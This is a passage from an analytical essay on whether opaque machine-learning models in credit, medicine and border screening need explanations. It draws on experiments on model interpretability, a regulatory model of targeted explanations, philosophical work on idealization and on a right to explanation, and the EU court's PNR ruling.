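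Reasons given by a person and explanations generated by a program also have different effects. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four purposes for which the law demands reasons: better and more just decisions, due process, respect for the people involved as agents, and the authority of the decision-maker. A judge who must write down her reasons is likely to decide more slowly and carefully, partly because colleagues and higher courts will read them. Generating an explanation for a refused applicant puts no such pressure on a program. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations for end users serve the first three purposes badly. They do serve the fourth, which is worrying because a persuasive explanation can make people accept a decision they ought to challenge.

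Even if a network and a loan officer are equally opaque, they aren't equivalent, because the duty to give reasons disciplines only the officer. Attaching an explanation to the network wouldn't restore the discipline the bank lost when it replaced her. The law sometimes accepts a substitute for reasons. Jurors, for example, don't have to explain their verdicts but must deliberate with one another. Defenders of testing can say that, for machines, trials and audits are a suitable substitute.

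### Do people catch more errors when they can see the model?

Seeing how a model works would add something valuable to testing if it helped people notice the model's mistakes, but Kroll doubts that it always does. Programs can produce explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones, and people already tend to believe what comes from a machine.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple linear model. Some saw a model with two features, in which each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000, and others saw a model with eight. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients and half saw only its prediction. The researchers chose the apartments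 and rounded the predictions so that little except the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and were then tested on twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model's predictions for them were far too high because it did not account for that ratio.

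People who were shown the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But on the ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people who were shown the eight-feature model as a black box. They would have done better to follow it, since the model was more accurate than they were. On an artificial apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model's mistake less than those who couldn't.

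| Experiment | People | Change in design | Effect of showing coefficients on correcting the three-bathroom error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates given before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half warned about unusual apartments | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

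The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. If $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the final estimate, the *weight of advice* is

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}.$$

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with visible coefficients and the eight-feature black box. It also made no difference whether the researchers said that the advice came from a model or from a human expert.

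Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd layout because the coefficients overloaded them with information. The fourth experiment supports this, because a plain warning that the apartment was unusual improved people's estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients.

These are large experiments, and the researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance. But the participants were laypeople pricing apartments for a small fee, and a doctor or a credit analyst might do better. The experiments also tested a readable model rather than an explanation fitted to an opaque one, so they count more directly against Rudin's hopes for human oversight than against surrogates. Readable models can still be useful, because an expert with time to study how one works can find errors that a busy user misses. The researchers themselves found the apartments that the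 model misprices by reading its coefficients and noticing the high value it gave a bathroom.

This complicates the popular compromise of permitting opaque models only if a person makes the final decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), which reviews the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against every clinical tool that lacks an explanation. That seems reasonable if the clinician can catch the tool's mistakes. In the apartment experiments, however, people with a model did better than people without one on ordinary apartments, but worse on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. A hospital that relies on human oversight should therefore test the doctor and the model together.

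### What a test says about next year, and about one applicant

A drug trial fixes a dose and a population, and the tablet sold next year will contain the same substance as the one tested. Even with drugs the match is imperfect, because doctors often treat patients who differ from those in trials, but a model's inputs can change much faster. The lender's network may have been trained on data from years of low unemployment and then be used in a recession, or on applicants from a region where the lender has just opened branches. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, a cancer-treatment program, differed in reliability between a New York hospital and one in Copenhagen.

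In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medicine can be a real problem if it undermines efforts to ensure that a model will generalise to new cases, or if it makes clinicians and machines decide less well together. An analyst who can read a model's rule about missed payments has some idea of how a recession will affect it. With an opaque network, she may have to wait to see how it performs, and ruling out a rare fault takes a very large number of tests without a failure.

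The usual answer is to keep monitoring the model after release. Kroll recommends regular measurement because the world changes and because developers' assumptions may have been wrong from the start. This works well where the correct answer is soon known, as it might be when a biopsy can confirm a model's reading of a scan. It is harder in lending, because loans take years to go bad and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some applicants whom the network rejects, ideally chosen at random, and accept the losses.

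Suppose the lender did this thoroughly and found that the network judged 95% of its 100,000 applicants correctly. Suppose also that 2,000 of them had credit histories from abroad, and that the network judged only 60% of these correctly. It would then have made 800 errors in this group and 4,200 among the other 98,000, whom it would have judged correctly about 95.7% of the time. The 95% figure is correct for the applicants as a whole, but it greatly overstates the network's accuracy for someone who has just moved to the country.

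The lender should report the network's accuracy for each group, but it can't do the same for a single applicant. Each figure describes how the network does on people who resemble her in some chosen respects, and she may differ from them in a way that matters. Even a perfect record in her group wouldn't show that the lender had entered her income correctly. Reliabilism could still be right about what the lender may believe, since it can be reasonable to trust a result that turns out to be wrong. But the applicant is asking whether her own case was handled properly, and some writers hold that she is owed reasons however accurate the network is.

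One reply is to make the lender pay for mistakes. Under *strict liability*, as Doshi-Velez and Kortz describe it, a defendant is liable for an injury it caused, even if it was not careless. An American consumer hurt by a badly designed product can recover damages without anyone asking how the manufacturer reached the design. The burden of inspection and testing falls on the manufacturer, which has the resources and expertise for it. If the same rule covered opaque models, the lender would have a strong reason to test them well, and its liability would not depend on whether anyone could explain the network.

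Strict liability suits visible injuries, such as an overdose of chemotherapy. It suits a refused loan much less well, because the applicant would first have to show that the refusal was a mistake and that it harmed her. It also imposes the consequences in Bovens's scheme without requiring much explanation. The lender could pay damages every year as a cost of business and never explain why it kept the network.

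An appeal comes closer to what the applicant wants. A loan officer could review her application again, correct any wrong data and decide for reasons he can state, without inspecting the network. The apartment experiments suggest that he should write down his own view before he sees the network's score, since people who committed to an answer first were not misled by the visible coefficients.

People also need to know when to appeal. Doshi-Velez and Kortz observe that society usually demands an explanation only when there is some reason to suspect an error, such as missing information, a forbidden input or different results for two similar people. A refused applicant who knows only that the network is 95% accurate has no such reason, and she can't easily compare herself with anyone else. The lender could help by showing her the data it used and by letting anyone appeal without giving grounds.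 If many people appealed, the lender would need more officers and would lose some of the savings that made the network attractive.

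## The view that a partial explanation suffices if it targets the right concern

An appeal corrects one decision at a time, and a refused applicant can't see whether the network treats people like her worse than others. A regulator with data on all 100,000 applicants can look for such a pattern without understanding the whole network, provided that the part the regulator can see bears on the difference in treatment that is the concern. On this view, a targeted explanation can leave most of a model opaque and still be enough for whoever asked for it.

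Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, turned the idea into a mathematical model and tested it on American credit records. In their model, a lender wants the most accurate predictions of repayment. A regulator may also want smaller differences between racial groups, or scores that hold up in a recession. She can't examine the lender's whole model, because it has too many parameters or because the lender keeps it secret. Instead she sees a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen variables. This regression is a kind of surrogate, and many different models can produce the same one.

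She can ban complex models, so that the lender must use a linear formula in a few variables, which she can read in full and therefore dictate. Or she can allow any model whose regression has the coefficients she sets, and the lender then picks the most accurate model that meets this condition.

### An example with two variables

Suppose the lender predicts repayment from two yes-or-no facts: whether an applicant has defaulted before ($x_1$), and whether she has a home-equity line of credit, which lets her borrow against her house ($x_2$). Half of all applicants have defaulted, a share $q$ have the credit line, and the two facts are independent. There are only four kinds of applicant, so four numbers describe any possible model:

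$$f(x) = \theta_0 + (x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\theta_1 + (x_2 - q)\,\theta_2 + (x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})(x_2 - q)\,\theta_{12}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the average score, $\theta_1$ is the average difference that a past default makes, and $\theta_2$ is the average difference that the credit line makes. The last number, $\theta_{12}$, measures how much the effect of one fact depends on the other.

Blattner and colleagues imagine that the credit line is a good sign when the economy is doing well and a bad sign in a recession. The lender cares about the average over good and bad times, so it might count the credit line in an applicant's favour. The regulator worries about the recession and wants the credit line to count against her. The numbers below are invented, with $q = 0.3$.

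| Coefficient | Lender wants | Regulator wants | Result if the regression covers past default | Result if it covers the credit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_0$ | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 (regulator sets it) | 0.85 (regulator sets it) |
| $\theta_1$ | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 (regulator sets it) | −0.20 (lender sets it) |
| $\theta_2$ | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.05 (lender sets it) | −0.10 (regulator sets it) |
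| $\theta_{12}$ | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 (lender sets it) | +0.10 (lender sets it) |

If the regulator sees a regression on past default, she can fix $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, while the lender sets the other two as it would have without her. This is because the part of the score that the regression leaves out is uncorrelated with the part it captures, so the lender's squared error splits into a separate term for each part, and her fixing one part gives the lender no reason to change the other. Her regulation then achieves nothing, because she and the lender already agreed about past defaults. If she sees a regression on the credit line instead, she fixes $\theta_2$, which removes the disagreement.

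### When to allow a complex model, and what to ask about it

Let $f$ now be the most accurate model and $f^P$ the one the regulator would choose. Write $S_1$ for the variables in the explanation and $S_2$ for those in the simple model that a ban would permit. Theorem 1 covers the case where regulator and lender disagree about what score a given applicant should get. Allowing complexity is then better for the regulator exactly when

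$$\min_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - f^P(x) - x_{S_1}'\beta)^2\big] \;<\; \min_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(f^P(x) - x_{S_2}'\beta)^2\big].$$

The left side is the disagreement that remains after she has corrected as much as the explanation allows. The right side is what she loses by limiting her preferred model to a few variables. She should therefore allow complex models if the difference between the two models is easier to explain than her preferred model is.

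In the example, a regression on past default leaves the whole disagreement about the credit line unresolved. Her loss from that disagreement is $0.21 \times 0.15^2 \approx 0.0047$, where 0.21 is the variance of $x_2$ and 0.15 is the gap between +0.05 and −0.10. A simple model that used only past default would ignore the credit line and give her a loss of about 0.0026, so she would do better to ban complex models. But if her regression covers the credit line, the first loss falls to zero and she should allow complex models.

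The theorem is compatible with Rudin's rule. If a readable model could match the regulator's target, the right side would be zero and no complex model could do better. Blattner and colleagues disagree with her mainly about how often a readable model can match the target.

The result is different if both parties would score each person the same way and differ only in whom they care about. For example, a hospital may care about its own patients, while the vendor of a screening program optimised it for a different group. A flexible enough model can be right about every kind of patient, which leaves the hospital nothing to correct. A simple model has to compromise between kinds of patient, and the vendor would choose the compromise that suits its own group. However, the flexible model can only be right about everyone if there is plenty of data on everyone. A lender with only 2,000 applicants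 from abroad might want accurate scores for them and still fail for lack of examples.

Most explanation tools try to account for as much of a model's behaviour as possible. In the example, such a general explanation would cover past default, which moves the scores far more than the credit line does, and so it would miss the dispute. Theorem 2 describes the best choice when the lender may use any model. The regulator should pick the set of variables

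$$S^* = \arg\min_{S}\, \mathbb{E}_\eta \min_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - f^P(x) - x_S'\beta)^2\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\eta$ averages over what she thinks the data might turn out to look like. This is the left side of the earlier condition, made as small as possible. She should choose the variables that best account for the disagreement, whether or not they account for much of the model.

For a regulator who penalises differences in average scores between a majority and a minority, the best variables to include in an explanation are the ones that best predict which group a person belongs to, even if they predict repayment badly. Fidelity is therefore the wrong test, because a surrogate tree that matches the network on 96% of applications could still leave out what she needs to know about those differences.

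### The credit-card study

To test this on real data, Blattner and colleagues took about 300,000 credit-bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on four-fifths of the files and tested them on the rest. The models used 518 variables, none of which was race, to predict whether a borrower would default within 24 months. To measure differences between groups, the researchers inferred from names and addresses which borrowers belonged to a minority, about a fifth of the sample.

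They then simulated a lender that approves anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%, and a regulator who sees a regression on five variables. There are more than 300 billion ways to choose five variables from 518, so they used an approximate method to pick the five.

| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
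| The same with a general explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| The same with a targeted explanation | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Lender's five-variable model | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Regulator's five-variable model | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |
| Regulator's preferred complex model | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.1077 |

Without a constraint, the lender approved majority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often. The general explanation reduced the gap to 0.9 points and the targeted one to almost nothing. The two explanations drew on rather different variables. The general one relied on records of late payment, which predict default, while the targeted one included average card limits and whether people pay off their balance each month, which reflect how much credit people can get and how they use it.

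Simple models reduced disparity more than the paper's introduction states. In the results, the gap fell by 2.8 points, to 1.8, if the lender chose the five-variable model, and by 3.6 points, to 1.0, if the regulator did. The introduction gives a reduction of only 1.0 point, which would make simple models look nearly useless against disparity. The targeted explanation still did better on approvals, and with a lower error, but its advantage is smaller than the introduction implies.

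It is debatable whether the loss of predictive power was small, as Blattner and colleagues say. The unconstrained model accounted for about 28% of the variation in repayment, the model with the targeted constraint for about 21%, and the five-variable model for about 15%. The targeted constraint therefore preserved less than half of the predictive power the lender had gained from complexity, and the resulting model was no better than a logistic regression on a single commercial credit score. The groups' average scores still differed by 4 points under that constraint, slightly more than under the regulator's five-variable model. A lender with a different cut-off, or one that set interest rates by score, might still treat the groups quite differently.

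The comparison also depends on whether "simple" means linear or having few variables. An ordinary linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the boosted trees, so most of the five-variable model's disadvantage came from dropping 513 variables, not from being linear. The results were similar with ten or twenty variables. However, the study didn't include the additive models and optimised trees that Rudin's group recommends, so it can't show that the best readable model would have done worse.

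In a second test, on recessions, the researchers added 50,000 people whom lenders had recently rejected, and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad ones. Targeting hardly mattered this time, because both explanations used credit-history variables. The lender's error in bad times fell from 0.1778 to 0.1564 with the general explanation and to 0.1555 with the targeted one. In good times, the targeted constraint raised the lender's error from 0.0932 to 0.1246.

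Blattner and colleagues conclude that both the regulator and the lender prefer a constrained complex model to a simple one. In the recession test, that conclusion depends on who chooses the simple model. With bad times weighted at 20%, as the lender weights them, the lender's error was about 0.131 under the targeted constraint and 0.142 with the regulator's five-variable model, but 0.123 with the five-variable model the lender would have chosen.

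These figures come from the July 2023 version. In the abstract of the latest revision, from May 2024, Blattner and colleagues keep the same main claims. They now word the condition in terms of performance, saying that a ban is inefficient if the two parties' aims don't differ too much and complex models predict sufficiently better than simple ones.

### What the regulator has to know beforehand

The regulator in this model knows a lot. She knows how the data are distributed and understands her own target well enough to work out what coefficients it would have. In the study, this meant training her own boosted trees on the lender's data.

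A regulator with those resources may not need an explanation to deal with group differences, because she could measure the gap in average scores and cap it. As Blattner and colleagues observe, a penalty on the gap works like such a cap, and a lender that cared only about accuracy would respond to the right cap by choosing the regulator's preferred model. In the study, that would have given a score gap of 0.9 points and an error of 0.1077. For this concern, then, testing the model's outputs works better than a partial explanation. The explanation is more useful when she can't easily measure the outcome she fears, such as losses in a future recession.

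Linear explanations can also miss interactions between variables. Neither regression in the two-variable example reveals $\theta_{12}$. If the dispute were about people who have both a past default and a credit line, the regulator could look at either variable and find nothing wrong. A variable that helps some applicants and hurts as many others by the same amount would seem to have no effect.

The assumption of squared error keeps the lender from reacting. Under other measures of success, the lender might adjust the part of the model she can't see to make up for what she has fixed. Blattner and colleagues expect similar results for yes-or-no decisions but do not prove them. They also assume that the lender uses its freedom only to predict better. A lender that wanted to avoid minority borrowers for other reasons could comply with all five fixed coefficients and discriminate through the remaining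 513 variables.

The biggest difficulty for this view is a concern that nobody has foreseen. If the regulator in the example had expected trouble over past defaults, she would have fixed a coefficient that was never in dispute and been no better off than without regulation. She might have been worse off, because the coefficients would have looked right and she might have stopped checking. In the pneumonia project, nobody was searching for a rule about asthma. The doctors could have had an excellent explanation of how the model treated men and women and still not learned of that rule.

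A regulator could add more explanations, but each new concern may bring another five variables, and if she has many concerns she would end up trying to read most of the model. She could also leave some questions for later. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes when a legal rule applies from when someone checks compliance. Either can happen before training, between training and deployment, or after deployment. A lender that keeps its model and data can produce a new explanation when complaints or a run of errors reveal a new concern, although by then the model will have harmed some people.

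Blattner and colleagues also consider fines for bad results. Fines don't require anyone to identify the faulty variable in advance, but they come late, and it is hard to tell from a bad result whether the lender chose badly or was unlucky. A cautious lender might respond by refusing too many applicants.

### Explanations that are false in detail

The five-variable regression is false as a description of how the lender's model works, since boosted trees don't add up five weighted variables, but the regulator still learns something from it. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) offers a philosophical account of how this is possible.

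Fleisher is replying to critics such as Rudin, who infer that an explanation tool can't provide real understanding because it works differently from the original model and sometimes disagrees with it. He accepts both facts but rejects the inference, because scientists routinely gain understanding from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. They do interact, but a student who learns the law understands something new about why gases behave as they do. Such useful falsehoods are called *idealizations*.

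His main example is LIME, a tool that explains one decision at a time. To explain a refused loan, LIME makes many copies of the application, changes details such as salary or debt, and runs the original model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to copies most like the real application. The coefficients indicate which features mattered most to this decision.

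Fleisher argues that LIME's distortions serve the same purposes as those in science. They make the explanation simple enough to grasp. They mark minor features as unimportant by setting their influence to zero, much as the ideal gas law does with collisions between molecules. They also leave out some things that do matter, so that people can see the pattern they care about. Biologists do this when they use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food. Similarly, LIME ignores large changes to an application, but an applicant is usually more interested in what a small rise in income would do.

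In one well-known case, LIME showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background. The program was reliable on the pictures it had but would have failed on others. LIME has an advantage here over the targeted explanations in the credit study, because nobody had to suspect snow in advance. A developer who looks at what drives individual decisions can sometimes find a fault that she wouldn't have known to ask about.

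Mittelstadt and colleagues made the same comparison with science, but they doubt that most such approximations help people understand a model. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is no objection, but thinks he is too lenient about the existing tools. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 km, and nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. As a result, farms got a disproportionate share of the blame, and the government's health institute later dropped the assumption.

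By Sullivan's standard, a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the result. Physicists can check this for the gas law by adding the missing interactions back term by term and seeing that each contributes less than the last. They also know that the law fails at high pressure. Sullivan found that the leading tools that rank features or offer counterfactuals often fail to meet this standard. In one comparison she cites, the best feature-ranking method agreed with the model it explained only about 85% of the time.

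The nitrogen case fits the idea of targeting. A simplification that might have been harmless in an estimate of total pollution was unacceptable once people were arguing about who had caused the pollution. Whether an explanation is good enough depends on the dispute, so the people who build it need to know what people are disputing.

Some falsehood in an explanation may be unavoidable. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites results that for most non-trivial models it is computationally intractable to produce an explanation that is both interpretable and perfectly faithful. These results support Fleisher against anyone who demands perfect fidelity, but they don't help a user decide whether a particular explanation distorts something important.

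Fleisher concedes that good uses of these tools may currently be rare. Different tools often rank different features as the most important for the same decision, and people can manipulate some of the tools. In a later talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (2023), he called this disagreement one of the biggest problems for such methods. His argument shows that a partial explanation can provide understanding, but not how often it does.

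There is also a dispute about whether this kind of understanding helps anyone judge a decision. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen holds that explanation tools don't let researchers check, even in theory, whether a system's classifications are morally and socially acceptable. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that common tools do provide ways to check the decisions. He seems right about cases like a loan model that gives great weight to race, where seeing the feature is enough to raise the objection. It is less clear how a list of features would help someone who accepts that the bank used her income and thinks it was wrong to do so.

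Fleisher himself sets a stricter condition for what a bank tells an applicant it refuses. If the bank says her income was too low, that must be why it refused her, or it has failed to respect her right to an explanation. An idealized account of the network could satisfy a regulator who wants to compare groups and still give this applicant a false reason.

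## The view that people are owed reasons, and the laws that bar some opaque systems

Someone who is refused a loan needs the true reason because she may want to act on it. If the bank says her income was too low, she can show that it misread her payslip, or wait until she earns more. A false reason would lead her to try to fix the wrong problem. Some philosophers conclude that the bank owes her an explanation she can use, even if its model is very accurate, and courts and legislatures have written duties of this kind into law.

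### What people do with reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues for such a duty in *The Right to Explanation*. One of her cases is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to find poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers the city fired partly because of their scores couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain.

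Vredenburgh says that the teachers lacked *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and to pursue those interests under a set of rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She thinks this ability matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, such as courts, welfare offices, and private bodies that distribute important goods. Power in such institutions is unequal, and outsiders rarely know how they work.

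On her account, an interest becomes a right if it is important and under threat, if the proposed protection serves it better than the alternatives do, and if nobody could reasonably reject the burden that the protection imposes. To protect self-advocacy, she would require two kinds of explanation. A *normative explanation* gives the rule and the main reasons for it. A *causal explanation* describes what generally produces the outcome that the rule rewards. A bank might give the first kind by saying that it refuses people whose debts are large relative to their income because such people often default. It might give the second by adding that borrowers who clear their card balances first tend to repay. This causal explanation describes borrowers in general, so the bank could give it without knowing anything about the inside of its network.

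Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of a fault isn't enough. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Vredenburgh asks what would have happened to an applicant whose father was not a lawyer. Such an applicant might know that the test had kept him from getting the job, but not what it was meant to measure or whether it measured that well.

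Bram Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, gives more weight to planning. He imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects candidates for every government job. The system is fair, and no other method selects better candidates. Applicants can ask for a second assessment without AI, and the government answers for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants to work for the government can't tell whether to spend the next year on an exchange programme, a mathematics course or the student union. Vaassen concludes that even an excellent opaque system can undermine people's autonomy, by which he means their ability to shape their lives according to their own goals.

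This is a good reply to anyone who thinks tests and appeals are enough, because the student in the example hasn't applied yet and has nothing to appeal.

### How much may stay unexplained on this view

Neither philosopher asks for a full account of the model. For Vaassen, a system is opaque to a person to the extent that she can't grasp what causes its outcomes. One thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving the other causes alone, goes with a change in the second or in its probability. The person therefore needs to know only those effects of the inputs on the output that hold across most circumstances. For example, she should know if almost nobody gets a government job without a degree. It would be useless to learn that a Twitter name without numerals raises the chances of one narrow group of applicants by 0.02%.

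People can look for these patterns by varying the inputs and recording the outputs, without examining the model's internals. Too much internal detail could even make an explanation worthless. An applicant learns nothing useful from hearing that her form activated one numbered node and inhibited another, although this may be true.

Vaassen admits that such methods may omit something crucial or mistake a correlation for a cause, and he thinks developers must check for these errors case by case. He also accepts Rudin's point that a lender rarely knows which change would be easiest for a particular applicant. He would give people several realistic options to choose from, but he doesn't know whether this would be practical.

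Vredenburgh is more willing to accept an approximate account. On her view, an institution may make decisions with a complex model and explain them with simpler rules that are only roughly true of the model. Her example is the Australian government's program for detecting overpaid welfare, which spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. If a seasonal worker earned $26,000 in half the year and nothing in the other half, the program would assume she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing how the program had handled their own files.

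General rules worked there because the fault was in the general rule. They would work less well for the lender with 100,000 applications, whose surrogate tree gives the wrong output for 4,000 of them. Vredenburgh herself says that false explanations are useless or harmful, and a refused applicant among the 4,000 would get one. Her main remedy is free expert help, like the help caseworkers give people in welfare systems. An adviser who sees many refusals could notice systematic faults that no single applicant could, but might be no better able than the lender to explain one odd refusal.

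Vredenburgh accepts that some processes may be too complex for any simple account to be accurate, and she proposes a test for when to forbid them. If little is at stake, the right to explanation doesn't apply. If the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or concerns something people are entitled to, the right rules out an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to comply. If the decision distributes a benefit, a more abstract explanation is enough, because fair competition only requires that applicants be about equally well informed. The detail required also depends on the surrounding institutions. If lenders use many different scoring models, for example, she thinks personalised explanations of any one of them matter less.

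The argument depends heavily on the line between entitlements and benefits, and people will dispute where it falls. Vredenburgh treats credit as more like an entitlement than a job is, partly because American law requires reasons for every refusal of credit. In hiring, the law requires a justification only where there is some evidence of discrimination. Under one rule of thumb, which the American employment agency published in 1979, there is such evidence when an employer selects one group at less than about 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate. If an employer took 10% of male applicants and 7% of female ones, the ratio would be 70%, and the employer would have to defend its procedure.

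### Objections to a right to explanation

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) deny that self-advocacy can support a general right to an explanation. An explanation that serves self-advocacy must track the truth and be open to an independent check. They argue that in many decisions nobody can state the criteria in advance, so the decision-maker has to discover them, and that requiring reliable, checkable explanations in these cases makes the decisions less accurate. For example, an experienced editor may be able to pick promising manuscripts without being able to list what makes them promising. She would probably choose worse if she had to rely only on grounds that she could state and others could verify.

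Cordasco and Véliz still think that organisations owe detailed explanations in some cases, for reasons of legality, fairness or trust, so much of the dispute is about how far the duty extends. Their objection also depends on how much accuracy people lose. Rudin's comparisons suggest that the loss is often small for credit data, so a bank could rarely rely on the objection. An employer looking for unusual talent might have a better case.

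Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation people have reason to want is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead. This would suit an auditor who is comparing groups, but it doesn't help Vaassen's student, who still can't plan even though GOV-1's outcomes are excellent by assumption.

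The objection I find most persuasive is that an account of what caused a decision may be less useful than a rule people can dispute. A loan applicant who learns that her score fell because she had moved house twice can plan to stay where she is. But if she moved to leave a violent partner, she will want the lender to defend the rule. Vredenburgh's normative explanations include the reasons for the rule, whereas Vaassen's account of transparency doesn't require them.

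If that is right, the lender could use an opaque model as long as a person makes the decision for reasons she can state. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) reaches roughly this conclusion. It recommends against systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs, but it would allow opaque systems in supporting roles, even for high-risk decisions, because what matters is the ability to explain the decision. A loan officer might let a network search for missing documents or unusual entries and then apply the bank's published rules herself. If she instead approves whatever the network scores highly and thinks of reasons afterwards, those reasons only appear to explain the decision.

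Explanations also depend on other protections. Vredenburgh points out that someone who learns why the state stopped their benefits can't get the decision overturned if there is no appeal, and that people won't appeal if they can't tell whether they have grounds. Sometimes it would be better to reduce the need for advice. If there are only a few ways to get a decent job, creating more would be better than carefully explaining the entry rules.

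### Screening air passengers

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set the best-known legal limit in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains*. A Belgian non-profit had challenged Belgium's version of a 2016 EU directive, under which airlines send booking records to a special unit in each member state. These records include seat, luggage weight, payment details, and requests for special meals or medical help (Kuşkonmaz, 2023, *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*).

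The unit uses a computer to compare each record with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals whom nobody yet suspects. If the computer finds a match, an official must review the case individually before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. The Court stressed this review because automated matching produces a fairly substantial number of false alarms.

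In paragraph 194, the Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out machine learning in self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights, "without human intervention or review". In paragraph 195, it added a reason that doesn't depend on this wording. Because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a particular passenger. The official's review could then become pointless, and the passenger might lose her right to an effective remedy in court, especially if she wanted to argue that the result was discriminatory.

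Under paragraph 210 of the judgment, a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not show her the criteria during the administrative procedure. Under paragraph 211, the court that reviews the decision must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works, and the passenger must be able to do the same unless state security is at risk. The data protection officer must also have access to the criteria. How much may stay hidden therefore depends on the forum and the stage of the dispute.

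### Does the judgment bar all machine learning?

Kuşkonmaz calls the result a de facto ban on machine-learning algorithms to the extent that they don't guarantee an effective remedy. She also reports that Thönnes reads it more cautiously, as a qualified prohibition. On his reading, the Court objected to systems that adapt without human intervention and are too opaque for people to challenge. An authority might then look for "the right AI", one without these features, and continue using AI.

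Kuşkonmaz thinks that would be hard. Choosing the inputs in advance doesn't make the learned rules pre-determined, so someone would have to examine the details of each system. She also expects border systems to keep taking in new data and updating their rules. Janneke Gerards finds paragraph 194 ambiguous. In Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), she suggests that it may permit machine learning for setting the criteria under very strict conditions. Another post on Verfassungsblog (2023) also calls the scope debatable, but says the Court clearly insists on meaningful human intervention.

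Whether a model changes during use is a separate concern from whether it is opaque, since developers can train a model, freeze it and have officials approve it before use. The table shows how both concerns apply to four possible screening systems.

| Screening system | Changes its criteria without review? | Can an official explain a match? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by officials | No | Yes | Allowed, with the other safeguards |
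| Readable rules learned from data, with officials approving each version | No | Yes | Probably allowed, though the widest reading would bar it |
| Neural network frozen after training | No | Often not | Disputed |
| Neural network that keeps learning in use | Yes | Often not | Barred |

Paragraph 194 supports the narrow reading, because it describes systems that change their criteria without human intervention or review, and a frozen network doesn't do that. But freezing a network doesn't make it easier to understand, so the concern in paragraph 195 remains. An authority that used one would still have to show how a passenger could decide whether to sue and how a court could examine the criteria. If it couldn't, I think it would probably lose under the broader reasoning, even though its system never changed. However, the Court said that understanding a match "might be impossible", so an authority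 could still prove that its own system's matches can be understood.

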